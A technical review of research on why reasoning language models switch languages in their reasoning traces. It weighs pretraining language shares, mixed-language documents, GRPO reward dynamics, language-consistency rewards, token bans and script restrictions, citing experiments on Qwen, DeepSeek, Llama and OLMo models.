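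The idea that mixed text teaches a model to switch languages is still an inference. Two teams trained models without mixed text, but they measured the models' skills and not the language of their output. When Wang, Li and colleagues replaced every mixed document with one in a single language, their small model became much worse at predicting Chinese. Shao and colleagues found that translation scores fell by 56% without bilingual documents, while reasoning scores moved by at most 4%. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) swapped words between English and Arabic at random in up to 60% of the documents eligible for mixing. The swaps make the language of the next word unpredictable, but the experiment tested only whether facts learned in one language carried over to the other, and they did not.

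### The share within mathematics

Documents that mix languages can explain an English phrase in a Chinese trace, but they don't explain well why Swahili and Telugu prompts produce traces entirely in English. For those traces, each language's share of the mathematical text is probably more important. A corpus can contain plenty of Telugu news but almost no worked mathematics in Telugu, in which case English may be the most likely continuation once the text starts to look like a solution.

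Mathematics, reasoning and code made up 42% of Llama 3's pretraining tokens, and Meta counted them separately from the 8% that were multilingual text. Meta does not state whether most of that 42% was English, but if it was, other languages had a far smaller share of the mathematics than of the whole corpus. Code makes the English share of a corpus hard to define. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) describes an earlier DeepSeek model whose corpus was 87% code and 13% English and Chinese text. Programming languages mostly use English keywords, so the English share of that corpus depends heavily on whether code counts as English.

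An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows that the language of mathematical text affects accuracy. DeepSeek trained copies of a general model with 1.3 billion parameters on different mathematical corpora, for 150 billion tokens each. One corpus was MathPile, more than 85% of which comes from arXiv, a repository of mostly English research papers. Another was DeepSeek's own corpus, mainly in English and Chinese.

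| Mathematical training | English school problems (GSM8K) | Chinese school problems (CMATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 12.3% |
| MathPile | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek's corpus | 23.8% | 41.5% |

Training on MathPile barely changed the model's accuracy on the English problems but reduced its accuracy on the Chinese ones to nearly zero. The comparison with DeepSeek's corpus is imperfect because MathPile is so small that the model went through it about 17 times, against just over once for DeepSeek's corpus. DeepSeek also recorded accuracy but not the language of the solutions, so the result supports the accuracy account as much as the prevalence account.

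### Language mixing before any fine-tuning

Base models offer a more direct test. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, the base model behind QwQ-32B-Preview, the MATH500 problems in both Chinese and English and prompted it to reason at length. It mixed languages on 74 of the 500 Chinese problems (14.8%) and on none of the English ones.

The asymmetry in Qwen's reasoning models is therefore already present after pretraining, as the prevalence account predicts. But overall language shares are unlikely to produce an asymmetry this large. With four English tokens per Chinese token, the simple calculation implies a switch on around 18 of the 500 English problems. English would have to outnumber Chinese by something like 25 to one for zero switches to be unsurprising. The gap of 128 to one between mixed documents fits much better, since it implies a switch on fewer than one English problem. The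 comparison is rough because Qwen's corpus may differ considerably from the two that Wang, Li and colleagues counted, and because one English word is enough to make a document mixed.

The switches were also heavily clustered. The model averaged 1.98 switches per Chinese problem, but 85% of the problems had none, so the rest averaged about 13 each. Even if every English passage took two switches, one into English and one back, passages occurring independently at that average rate would have appeared in about 63% of the problems. One likely reason for the clustering is that English already in the trace makes more English likely. Some problems may also be more likely to elicit English terms, and base models tend to repeat themselves, so a single looping answer can add dozens of switches.

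DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model in DeepSeek's own explanation, mixed languages on 32.2% of the Chinese problems. Li and colleagues disregard this result, among others, because the model's output was rambling. It would otherwise fit DeepSeek's explanation well.

Base models also learn from more than ordinary web text. *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists reasoning tasks and synthetic data in the pretraining corpus. If Qwen2.5's corpus had similar material, some of the English in its Chinese solutions may come from worked examples that developers added on purpose, before the stage described in the later-data account. The corpus alone also cannot explain how much the finished models mix languages. Fine-tuning reduced the rate of mixing from 14.8% to 8.8% in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the rate reached 77.4% in QwQ-32B-Preview.

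### Scripts inside the network

Researchers can look at what a base model writes after pretraining, or use the logit lens to see which token each layer of a finished model would produce. Wang and colleagues correlated each script's share of those logit-lens tokens with its share of the reasoning traces, across the seven difficulty levels of the logic puzzles.

Wang and colleagues did this for Arabic and Hindi prompts in three distilled R1 models, once for the prompt's own script and once for Latin script. The twelve correlations ranged from 0.72, for Latin script on Arabic prompts, to 0.996, for Arabic script. They conclude that language mixing reflects the model's internal preferences.

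Correlations over seven points are imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for the lowest value runs from about −0.08 to 0.95, so it is compatible with no relationship. The high values are more certain, but they could arise because both measurements change with difficulty. The two measurements are also not independent. The last layer's top token is usually the token the model writes, and each written token becomes input for the next step, so a trace that has moved into English may itself lead to more Latin script in the layers.

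Each model's pretraining corpus was fixed, so these results do not isolate its effect. The preference for Latin script could come from pretraining, the distillation examples or both, and the correlations would look the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace the cause back to training, and they suggest studying the composition of the data at each stage. Running the logit lens on the models before distillation would help separate the effects of pretraining and distillation. Testing the effect of the corpus itself requires models pretrained on different corpora.

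### Persian, Chinese and French

The prevalence account is easiest to defend for English and harder for the Persian that users saw in o1, or for Chinese as the usual second language. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's corpus, but *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) presents a method for estimating the language mix of a tokenizer's training data and applies it to the tokenizer for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a few months before o1.

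The usual method for building a tokenizer starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. The order of the merges is therefore a record of which pairs were most frequent. If $\alpha_i$ is the unknown share of language $i$, and $c_{i,p}$ is the count of pair $p$ in a sample of that language after all earlier merges, then the pair $m$ that came next must satisfy

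$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p.$$

Thousands of merges give thousands of such conditions, and the estimate is the set of shares that violates them least. The table compares these estimates with the amount of text in each of the same languages in OSCAR, a corpus from a late-2022 web crawl.

| Language | OSCAR web corpus (gigabytes) | GPT-4o tokenizer data (estimated) |
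|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 776 | 0.8% |
| English | 667 | about 28%, not counting code |
| Russian | 532 | 2.8% |
| Spanish | 424 | 2.8% |
| French | 372 | 2.9% |
| German | 357 | 1.8% |
| Arabic | 111 | 1.6% |
| Persian | 93 | 0.4% |

Persian has a small share in both columns, and more than a dozen languages other than English have larger shares of the tokenizer data. If o1 simply drifted into the most common languages, users should have seen French, Spanish and Russian well before Persian. Users' posts about Persian show that o1 doesn't switch only into the most common languages, but they can't establish that Persian appeared more often than its share would suggest. The posts are anecdotes that nobody counted, and users are probably more likely to post about a switch into Persian than about a few words of Spanish.

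The two columns conflict for Chinese, which is the largest language in the crawl but a small one in the tokenizer data. The unit of measurement is part of the problem, because the standard text encoding uses three bytes for a common Chinese character, two for a Russian letter and one for a plain Latin letter. Chinese drops to about the level of Russian and well below Spanish when counted in characters, although one Chinese character carries more meaning than one letter. The prevalence account can predict either Chinese or Spanish as the second language, depending on the corpus and the unit, so an advocate has to choose both before looking at the traces.

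Tokenizer-based estimates can also misstate the pretraining mix. Hayase and colleagues' method is extremely accurate when the samples resemble the text used to build the tokenizer. When they used Wikipedia samples for tokenizers built from web text in ten languages, the typical error was around 1.7 percentage points, twice the estimated share of Chinese. A developer may also build the tokenizer from different text than the model is trained on. About 48% of the data used to create the tokens that Meta added for Llama 3 was non-English, while 8% of the pretraining text was multilingual.

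Chinese was one of the two main languages in the pretraining corpus of DeepSeek's models, so its appearance in their traces is unsurprising. The Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 also uses some Chinese in its traces for Arabic puzzles, although multilingual text in all languages made up only 8% of Llama 3's corpus. Distillation also raised the model's entropy on those puzzles from 0.08 to 0.51, so the data used after pretraining is the more natural explanation for its use of Chinese.

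OLMo-3-7B-Think only partly fits the prevalence account. If its corpus was as heavily English as Dolma, the model should have trouble with both Chinese and Russian. It switched out of Chinese on most problems but stayed in Russian.

The amount of French text and the amount of mixed French and English text also don't explain why the distilled Qwen model reasoned in English on French questions but in German on German ones. French and German are almost the same size in the web crawl, and Shao and colleagues found slightly less mixed text for French and English (2.4%) than for German and English (2.8%). This comparison assumes that the two languages are not represented very differently in Qwen's corpus.

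## How reinforcement learning favours one language

QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on far more of the Chinese MATH500 problems than its base model did, and Li and colleagues attribute the increase to outcome-only reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers can systematically change the language of traces only if traces in one language earn more reward than traces in another.

### How GRPO scores a trace

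DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ traces with answers, and trace $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a trace is the distance of its reward from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes the tokens of traces with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of traces with a negative advantage less likely. For R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* gives a reward with two equally weighted parts:

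$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy part of the reward comes from checking the final answer with a rule or running the model's code against test cases. The format part comes from checking that the trace is between the right tags.

Training still affects which language the model uses, because every token in a trace shares the trace's advantage. Suppose the model answers a Chinese question 16 times (DeepSeek's group size), always in the right format. Six of the twelve Chinese traces are correct, as are three of the four English ones. The advantage is +0.88 for a correct trace and −1.13 for a wrong one. The English traces average +0.38 and the Chinese traces −0.13, so the update makes English more likely on questions like this one.

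If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every trace's reward equals the group's average, so the group has no effect on training. The language of traces can therefore shift only on questions that the model solves some of the time.

### An illustration with two languages

A simplified model shows what happens when such updates accumulate. It is an illustration and leaves out most of real training. Each trace is entirely in language $L$ or entirely in language $M$, and the model's success rates in the two languages, $a_L$ and $a_M$, stay fixed. A share $p$ of the traces is in $L$. Each update multiplies the probability of a language by $e^{\eta a}$, where $a$ is the success rate in that language and $\eta$ is a learning rate, and then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out of the odds:

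$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\eta\,(a_L - a_M)}$$

The odds of $L$ therefore grow by the same factor at every step, and the number of steps until $L$ reaches half of the traces is

$$t = \frac{\ln\big((1-p_0)/p_0\big)}{\eta\,(a_L-a_M)},$$

where $p_0$ is the share of $L$ at the start. Let the rate times the accuracy gap be 0.02, for example a rate of 0.2 and a gap of ten percentage points. If 2% of traces start out in $L$, it reaches half of them in about 195 steps. If only 0.02% do, it takes about 426 steps. A hundredfold difference at the start only about doubles the wait.

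The pretraining corpus can thus determine how common each language is when reinforcement learning begins, but accuracy determines which one becomes more common. A language with 2% of the traces overtakes one with 98% if it leads to more correct answers. If the two are equally accurate, the odds have no trend, however common either language was in pretraining. Even an accuracy gap too small to notice on a benchmark can be enough. With a gap of one point instead of ten, the 2% language needs about 1,950 steps to reach half of the traces, and R1-Zero trained for 10,400.

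The smooth formula is too optimistic for very rare languages. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 traces per question, so each step had 512 traces. On average, a language with a 2% share supplies about 10 of them, and one with a 0.02% share supplies 0.1. If $L$ has a 0.02% share, about nine steps in ten contain no trace in $L$, so there is nothing to reinforce. When a trace in $L$ does appear and its answer is wrong, the language becomes rarer still.

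The time needed also depends on the update rule. If training follows the plain gradient of expected reward with respect to the log odds, each step is also multiplied by $p(1-p)$. The 0.02% language then needs almost 90 times as long as the 2% language, instead of about twice as long. Real optimisers rescale their steps and may not match either version, but the rarer language takes longer in both.

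R1-Zero's training also penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy, which could have kept the original mix of languages in place. In the two-language setting, the odds of L over M in the best mix equal the reference odds times $e^{(a_L-a_M)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, so even a one-point gap (0.01) would allow the odds to grow about 22,000-fold. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty would not have held back a slow drift.

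### Evidence on the start and the direction

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on logic and mathematics puzzles in 11 languages, also with 512 traces per step. In some runs they added a reward for reasoning in the prompt's language, but only if the initial model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its traces, or about 13 per step. They used this threshold to choose runs and did not measure where training fails. The rule fits the earlier attempt to train Qwen3-8B to reason in Japanese, where the reward had no Japanese reasoning to strengthen until the model had extra Japanese pretraining.

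The Qwen3 base models all passed the threshold, but most of the finished models passed it only for Chinese. The training between the two versions therefore nearly eliminated the other languages from their traces.

The same experiments show that reinforcement learning can establish a default other than English. Dobler and colleagues trained models with prompts and rewarded reasoning in one non-English language, then tested them on prompts in languages absent from that training. The models reasoned in the training language in 51% of cases, in the prompt's language in 35% and in English in 9%. This default came from an explicit language reward rather than spontaneous drift, but it shows that 500 steps of reinforcement learning can override whatever preference for English the corpus had created.

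Competition between code and prose resembles the two-language model even more closely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) followed Qwen2.5-Math models, which initially solve some problems in Python and others in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning, the traces moved almost entirely to ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on AIME and MATH500, but Python was initially more accurate on the Minerva benchmark, where performance fell. An update based on the average gap between formats across the training problems can eliminate a format even where it works better, and the same could happen to a language.

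### Mixing before and after reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues compared models from successive training stages on the Chinese MATH500 problems. They prompted the base and instruct models to reason at length, so that short answers would not hide any language mixing.

| Model | Training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
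| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Adds fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Adds outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Later version of the same | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Adds fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning directly on V3-Base | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
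| R1 | Reasoning examples, language reward, further fine-tuning | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

The Qwen rows fit Li and colleagues' conclusion that mixing falls with fine-tuning and rises with outcome-only reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek rows are harder to reconcile with it. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so V3-Base and R1-Zero are the only pair in the table that differ by reinforcement learning alone. The share of problems with a language switch fell from 32.2% in V3-Base to 10.9% in R1-Zero. Li and colleagues reasonably set V3-Base aside because it rambled, but this removes the only controlled comparison. They acknowledge that they lack strictly controlled comparisons across stages, and they call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary.

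R1-Zero also switched languages on fewer problems than R1 (10.9% against 27.1%), although DeepSeek had tried to reduce mixing in R1. DeepSeek translated the first reasoning examples into the language of the question, added a language-consistency reward, and later discarded traces with mixed languages from the fine-tuning data. But R1-Zero wrote more than twice as large a share of its tokens outside Chinese as R1 did, so DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero as the worse mixer is correct by share of tokens and wrong by share of problems. R1-Zero switched about twice on each affected problem and R1 about 16 times, so R1-Zero's switches led to long foreign passages, while R1's mostly inserted a word or phrase.

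*DeepSeek-R1* reports that greedy decoding makes long-output reasoning models repeat themselves more and gives results that vary a lot between checkpoints. DeepSeek therefore used sampling to test its models, and it also used sampling during training.

To observe the change within a single training run, Li and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1 on English MATH500 problems and compared the scores of mixed-language responses with those of single-language responses. The model's developers had trained it by applying GRPO to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1.

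| Training step | Mixed responses | Score if mixed | Score if in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 and 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |

Up to step 800, this looks like what the two-language model describes, with mixed responses scoring higher and becoming more common. If we treat mixed and single-language responses as the two competing types, the odds of mixing grew by about 0.24% per step over the first 1,200 steps, roughly an eighth of the pace in the illustration. At this pace, a type with a 2% share would need about 1,600 steps to reach half.

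Li and colleagues write that mixed responses "consistently" outperform the others, but mixed responses scored lower at step 1,200, and their share still rose to 100%. The samples are small. Every share in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint, so the single-language score at step 1,200 probably comes from nine responses. The score gap at step 0 is only about one standard error.

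The starting point is also odd, because the small model already mixed languages in a quarter of its responses to English problems, while the larger distilled models in the same study never did on these problems. The small model may be less stable, but the difference is large enough that someone should inspect the responses before relying much on this run.

### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

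DeepSeek ran a cleaner experiment, in which it trained the same starting model with and without its language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of the language reward on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Language consistency gradually worsened during reinforcement learning without the reward but stayed stable with it. This is good evidence that outcome-based training can itself cause mixing, at least in a model that has already learned from R1's traces. DeepSeek does not report which languages replaced the target language, so the experiment does not show the direction of the drift.

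Results in mathematics were comparable with and without the language reward, and results in coding were slightly worse with it. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite this as a sign that mixing helps reasoning, but the evidence is weak, particularly because most of the work on mixing concerns mathematics, where the reward made little difference. The result is still compatible with the accuracy account, since a very small gap can greatly change the odds over thousands of steps.

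The formula also suggests why R1 still mixes languages. The reward is much better suited to preventing wholesale drift than to removing occasional stray words such as "undefined". A trace entirely in the wrong language loses a full point, which outweighs any plausible difference in accuracy. But only 0.38% of R1's tokens on the Chinese problems were not in Chinese, which would lower a trace's reward by about 0.004 points. In a group with both right and wrong answers, this has almost no effect on the advantages. If every answer in the group is right, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences, so there is still some pressure against stray words.

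Other experiments with language rewards found a clearer loss of accuracy. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the consistency reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gave a reward of 1 if the trace matched the prompt's language and 0 otherwise. Consistency improved for most languages, but accuracy fell, especially for languages with little training text. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between consistency and accuracy for Ukrainian.

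### Whether switching makes answers more accurate

The claim that switching helps can mean that English is a better language to reason in, or that alternating between languages is itself useful. Only the first has to be true for accuracy to explain the drift. Li and colleagues go further by describing mixing as a strategic behaviour.

Li and colleagues' main evidence is that QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the Chinese MATH500 problems fell from 90.6% to 85.0% when they banned English tokens, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). A p-value of this size implies that the ban changed the outcome on roughly 80 problems, around 54 for the worse and 26 for the better.

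On the 118 questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination, the ban raised accuracy instead. Results without a ban show the same split. The model did better with English prompts on MATH500 (92.6% against 90.6%) and AIME (53.3% against 36.7%), whose problems were originally written in English, and better with Chinese prompts on the Gaokao questions (87.7% against 84.3%). The more accurate language therefore seems to depend on where the problems come from, although the AIME difference is only five problems out of 30.

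### Why a ban on tokens can itself cause harm

A ban removes the forbidden tokens at each position and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the forbidden tokens have a total probability $b$, an allowed token's probability rises from $p$ to $p/(1-b)$. When $b$ is close to zero, the probabilities barely change. If "undefined" is forbidden and the model gives it a probability of 90%, the model has to choose among tokens that shared the remaining 10%, some of which may fit the sentence poorly.

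The damage can then spread, because the model has to continue from text that it would rarely have written. If a trace has four such positions, the unrestricted model would avoid English at all of them about once in 10,000 attempts. Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning has given it much practice at continuing from such text. A person who had to avoid a few familiar technical terms from a second language might also make more mistakes, even if that language were no better for mathematics.

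This harm is greatest where the model is most likely to switch languages, so a ban can make drift look useful even if it isn't. A good control would forbid equally likely words in the prompt's own language and measure how much accuracy falls. Li and colleagues report no such control. Damage from the ban could explain the drop in accuracy on MATH500 but not the rise on the Gaokao questions, so the rise is stronger evidence.

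### Choosing the switches

Li and colleagues also tried to improve the model's switches instead of banning them all. They generated complete answers with and without a switch at a given position, and labelled the switch as beneficial, harmful or neutral according to its effect on the final answer. Of the 2,670 positions from Gaokao problems, 76% were neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful. Some of the beneficial and harmful effects may be due to chance, because changing almost any word early in a long trace can lead to a different answer.

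They then trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations, to predict these labels. During generation, the probe blocked switches it classed as harmful and forced those it classed as beneficial. Li and colleagues report average gains of 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the Gaokao questions. Each test split held a fifth of the problems, so the gains amount to fewer than two of 100 MATH500 problems and less than one of 24 Gaokao questions. The probe often pushed toward English even on the Gaokao questions, which is mild evidence that selected switches can help where a general move to English does not. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning had taught the model to select them, because the probe would then have had little to add.

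### Restricting the script

Wang and colleagues tested more languages by restricting the trace to one script and leaving the answer unrestricted. The table shows average accuracy on the logic puzzles for three distilled R1 models.

| Prompt | No restriction | Prompt's script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
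| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

The gains in Latin script are hard to dismiss because the restriction could only have reduced them. For Hindi, the relative gains of 44% to 115% amount to 14 to 38 percentage points. But the 70-billion-parameter model often reasoned without end on Hindi puzzles and reached an answer only about three-quarters of the time. Unfinished attempts count as wrong, so some of its gain may come from finishing more often rather than from better logic.

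The 5% for Hindi in its own script is less trustworthy, because it may show either that these models cannot reason in Hindi or that they cannot work under the ban. In Arabic and Japanese, staying in the prompt's script barely lowered performance compared with free mixing. Performance on these prompts improved when the models switched entirely to another script, and their spontaneous mixing produced very little of that improvement.

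English, French and Chinese prompts all lost accuracy when the trace had to switch to the other major script. Keeping the trace in Chinese script lowered accuracy on Chinese prompts by only one point, a smaller drop than the ban on English caused on MATH500. The difference might be because logic puzzles need few of the technical terms that QwQ-32B-Preview tends to write in English. The French row doesn't show whether English works better than French, because both use Latin script.

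The 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% of the Arabic puzzles when it could use both Arabic script and Chinese characters, compared with 49% in Latin script and 35% without any restriction. This is the one exception to the advantage of Latin script, and it runs against Wang and colleagues' conclusion that allowing the prompt's script alongside another gives suboptimal results. The other two models gained much less from this combination or did slightly worse. Some models may therefore reason well in Chinese when given Arabic prompts, which could help explain the Chinese-dominated traces that Lin and Jurgens found for Arabic.

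These distilled models learned their reasoning by fine-tuning on R1's outputs, so they had not yet been through outcome-only training themselves. Such training could exploit large gaps like those in the table.

### Evidence that mixing goes with wrong answers

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. They used REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 English logic puzzles. Responses containing certain Chinese words generally scored lower than responses without them, and the team concluded that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability".

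This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. QwQ-32B-Preview often switched fully into English when it was already stuck, and the Qwen model may have produced Chinese for the same reason. Xie and colleagues suggest that the word "recheck", which also went with low scores, signals the model's uncertainty about its answer. Uncertainty could also explain the Chinese words.

Their training curves show Chinese words becoming more frequent in English responses over the first 1,800 steps, even though responses with such words tended to receive lower rewards. An accuracy advantage doesn't explain this well. Part of the increase may reflect length, because the average response grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues' restriction to Chinese characters also lowered accuracy on English prompts from 83% to 57%. There is thus little evidence that models switch from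 English into Chinese, the behaviour that drew attention to o1, because Chinese works better.

Lin and Jurgens distinguish between a trace's dominant language and how often it switches languages. They analysed 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, on prompts in seven languages including Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. The odds of a correct answer were about 54% higher when the trace was mostly in English than when it was mostly in the prompt's language. Answers were more often wrong when the trace switched languages frequently, but more often correct when its languages were more evenly balanced.

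The statistical model allows for the difficulty of each question, so hard questions producing more switches do not fully explain the pattern. Between two attempts at the same question, though, the one that goes wrong may switch more because it is going wrong. The smaller corpus of about 7,000 traces showed no significant effect of switch density. The results favour the idea that English is the better language for these prompts over the idea that frequent switching helps.

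### Comparing languages after training in each

Comparing models trained to reason in different languages avoids the problem with bans, because each model is trained in the language it has to use. Dobler and colleagues made this comparison by rewarding English reasoning in some runs and reasoning in the prompt's language in others. For prompts in the training language, English reasoning was better by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. They used one random seed per run, so differences for individual languages may partly be noise.

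These gaps are smaller than many of those in the table of restricted scripts. Practice in the prompt's language probably narrowed them. The gap that matters for spontaneous drift is the one before that practice, which may well be larger.

The advantage of English was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese and German. This roughly matches the traces that Tam and colleagues collected, in which models consistently reasoned in English when prompted in Swahili or Telugu, but often did not when prompted in Japanese. French is again an exception, because models often switch from French to English although they seem to gain little by it. Swahili and Telugu probably also have far less mathematical text in pretraining than Japanese, so the prevalence account predicts much the same order.

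## Base models with different language mixes under the same training

In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) put three models with different pretraining through the same reinforcement learning, which is one way to look for an effect of pretraining. Accuracy rises while the traces revert to the language that dominated pretraining. They call this outcome Cross-lingual Collapse, which was also the title of an earlier version of the paper.

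The models were OLMo2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their developers had already fine-tuned all three to follow instructions, so they are not strictly base models. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate the GSM8K school problems into Chinese, Korean, Ukrainian, Thai and Japanese. They redid translations that scored poorly on an automatic quality measure and checked that every number matched the original. They then trained each model on each language separately with GRPO, for a total of 15 runs, and rewarded only correct answers.

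To measure the language of a trace, they removed formulas and sorted the remaining words by script, counting Cyrillic words as Ukrainian and Latin ones as English. This method would count Russian as Ukrainian and may count some Chinese as Japanese.

In the run with Llama on Ukrainian problems, the share of Ukrainian words in the traces fell steeply between about steps 100 and 250, while accuracy rose sharply. In one published example, the model got a problem wrong in Ukrainian at step 100 and right in English at step 200.

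### Five languages and three models

The table shows accuracy on the translated GSM8K test problems and the target-language share of the traces, before and after training. The values before training were calculated from the changes that Park and colleagues report.

| Language | OLMo accuracy | OLMo share | Llama accuracy | Llama share | Qwen accuracy | Qwen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 25.5 → 59.8% | 75.8 → 0.3% | 62.0 → 69.4% | 95.5 → 94.1% | 62.1 → 63.4% | 92.3 → 92.9% |
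| Japanese | 7.2 → 52.6% | 86.2 → 2.3% | 56.0 → 62.6% | 97.0 → 96.4% | 35.6 → 43.1% | 96.5 → 95.8% |
| Korean | 6.6 → 46.5% | 93.7 → 14.3% | 46.8 → 61.3% | 90.5 → 82.4% | 38.7 → 42.2% | 96.7 → 94.3% |
| Thai | 2.5 → 29.7% | 81.7 → 1.4% | 58.3 → 74.6% | 94.2 → 84.1% | 36.6 → 68.3% | 87.2 → 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 7.4 → 45.2% | 75.8 → 0.3% | 53.8 → 70.9% | 82.9 → 0.3% | 34.8 → 39.7% | 98.8 → 99.3% |

OLMo switched from all five languages to English, while Llama switched only from Ukrainian and Qwen only from Thai. The prevalence account predicts this because OLMo's pretraining was the most heavily English. The accuracy account also predicts it, because OLMo solved 70.8% of the problems in English before training and at most 25.5% in any of the other languages.

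Accuracy can also rise without a change of language. Llama gained 16.3 percentage points in Thai while most of its words stayed Thai, almost as much as the 17.1 points it gained in Ukrainian by moving to English.

The same pattern appeared in larger models. OLMo-2-7B dropped to 0.3% Chinese and 0.2% Korean, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed above 90% in both. The smaller Llama had also mostly kept these two languages, so these results don't show whether a larger Llama would keep Ukrainian.

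Park and colleagues also compared OLMo-2-7B's answers to the same problems in Chinese and English. Training on Chinese problems raised the share solved in both languages from 46.4% to 79.7%, and cut the share solved only in English from 35.8% to 9.9%. They take this as a sign that the model now handles Chinese prompts through its stronger English reasoning. They also note that the trained model solved 95.7% of the problems it got right in Chinese in English too, but this adds little support because the share works out to 93.7% for the untrained model. The traces are better evidence, since 87.7% of their words were English.

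The comparison has serious limits as a test of pretraining. The three models differ in size, architecture, tokenizer and fine-tuning as well as in their corpora, and nobody altered a model's corpus to test its effect. Park and colleagues classify OLMo as English-dominant, but not Llama or Qwen, because the OLMo report covers only English, while the documentation for Llama and Qwen describes multilingual abilities. This is a weak basis for classifying Llama in particular, since Meta put the multilingual share of Llama 3's pretraining tokens at about 8%. OLMo and Llama may therefore both be mostly English models, with Llama having seen somewhat more of other languages.

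### Thai and Ukrainian

Park and colleagues summarise the Llama and Qwen results by ranking the languages by resources, or roughly how much text exists in each. Chinese and Japanese hardly drift, Korean drifts moderately, and Thai and Ukrainian can collapse. They acknowledge that the results for Thai and Ukrainian are inconsistent across models.

A simple ranking by corpus share does not easily explain this inconsistency. If Ukrainian collapses in Llama because it is rarer than Thai, it should also collapse before Thai in Qwen, but there Thai collapsed first. The order could differ between the two corpora, with more Thai than Ukrainian in Llama's and more Ukrainian than Thai in Qwen's, but neither developer has published the shares needed to check this. Fine-tuning could also have favoured different languages in the two models.

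The script-based count is another possible explanation. Some of Qwen's 99.3% "Ukrainian" could be Russian, a much larger language, because both use Cyrillic and a switch between them would not change the measured share. Thai has its own script, so any switch to another language would lower its share. A language classifier could easily check the Ukrainian traces for Russian. A similar check would be useful for Japanese, because a distilled Qwen model mostly produced Chinese when Qi and colleagues told it to reason in Japanese.

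### English in the traces before training

The models' output before training may be a better guide to which runs collapse than their corpora. Before training, English words made up 16.0% of Llama's traces on Ukrainian problems and 9.4% of Qwen's on Thai problems, calculated by subtracting the reported change from the final share. These were the highest starting shares among the ten Llama and Qwen runs, and only these two runs collapsed. Qwen's Ukrainian run, which did not collapse, started at 0.7%.

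This appears to give only modest support to the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever English is already there, because the differences in starting English are small. Llama started with 8.8% English words on Chinese problems, almost as many as Qwen on Thai ones, yet its Chinese share barely moved. OLMo's Korean share collapsed even though it started with only 5.2% English.

The accuracy gap between English and the target language doesn't predict the collapses by itself either. Before training, Qwen's accuracy was 37.3 points higher on the English problems than on the Thai ones and 39.1 points higher than on the Ukrainian ones, so the gap alone would make a switch away from Ukrainian slightly more likely than one away from Thai.

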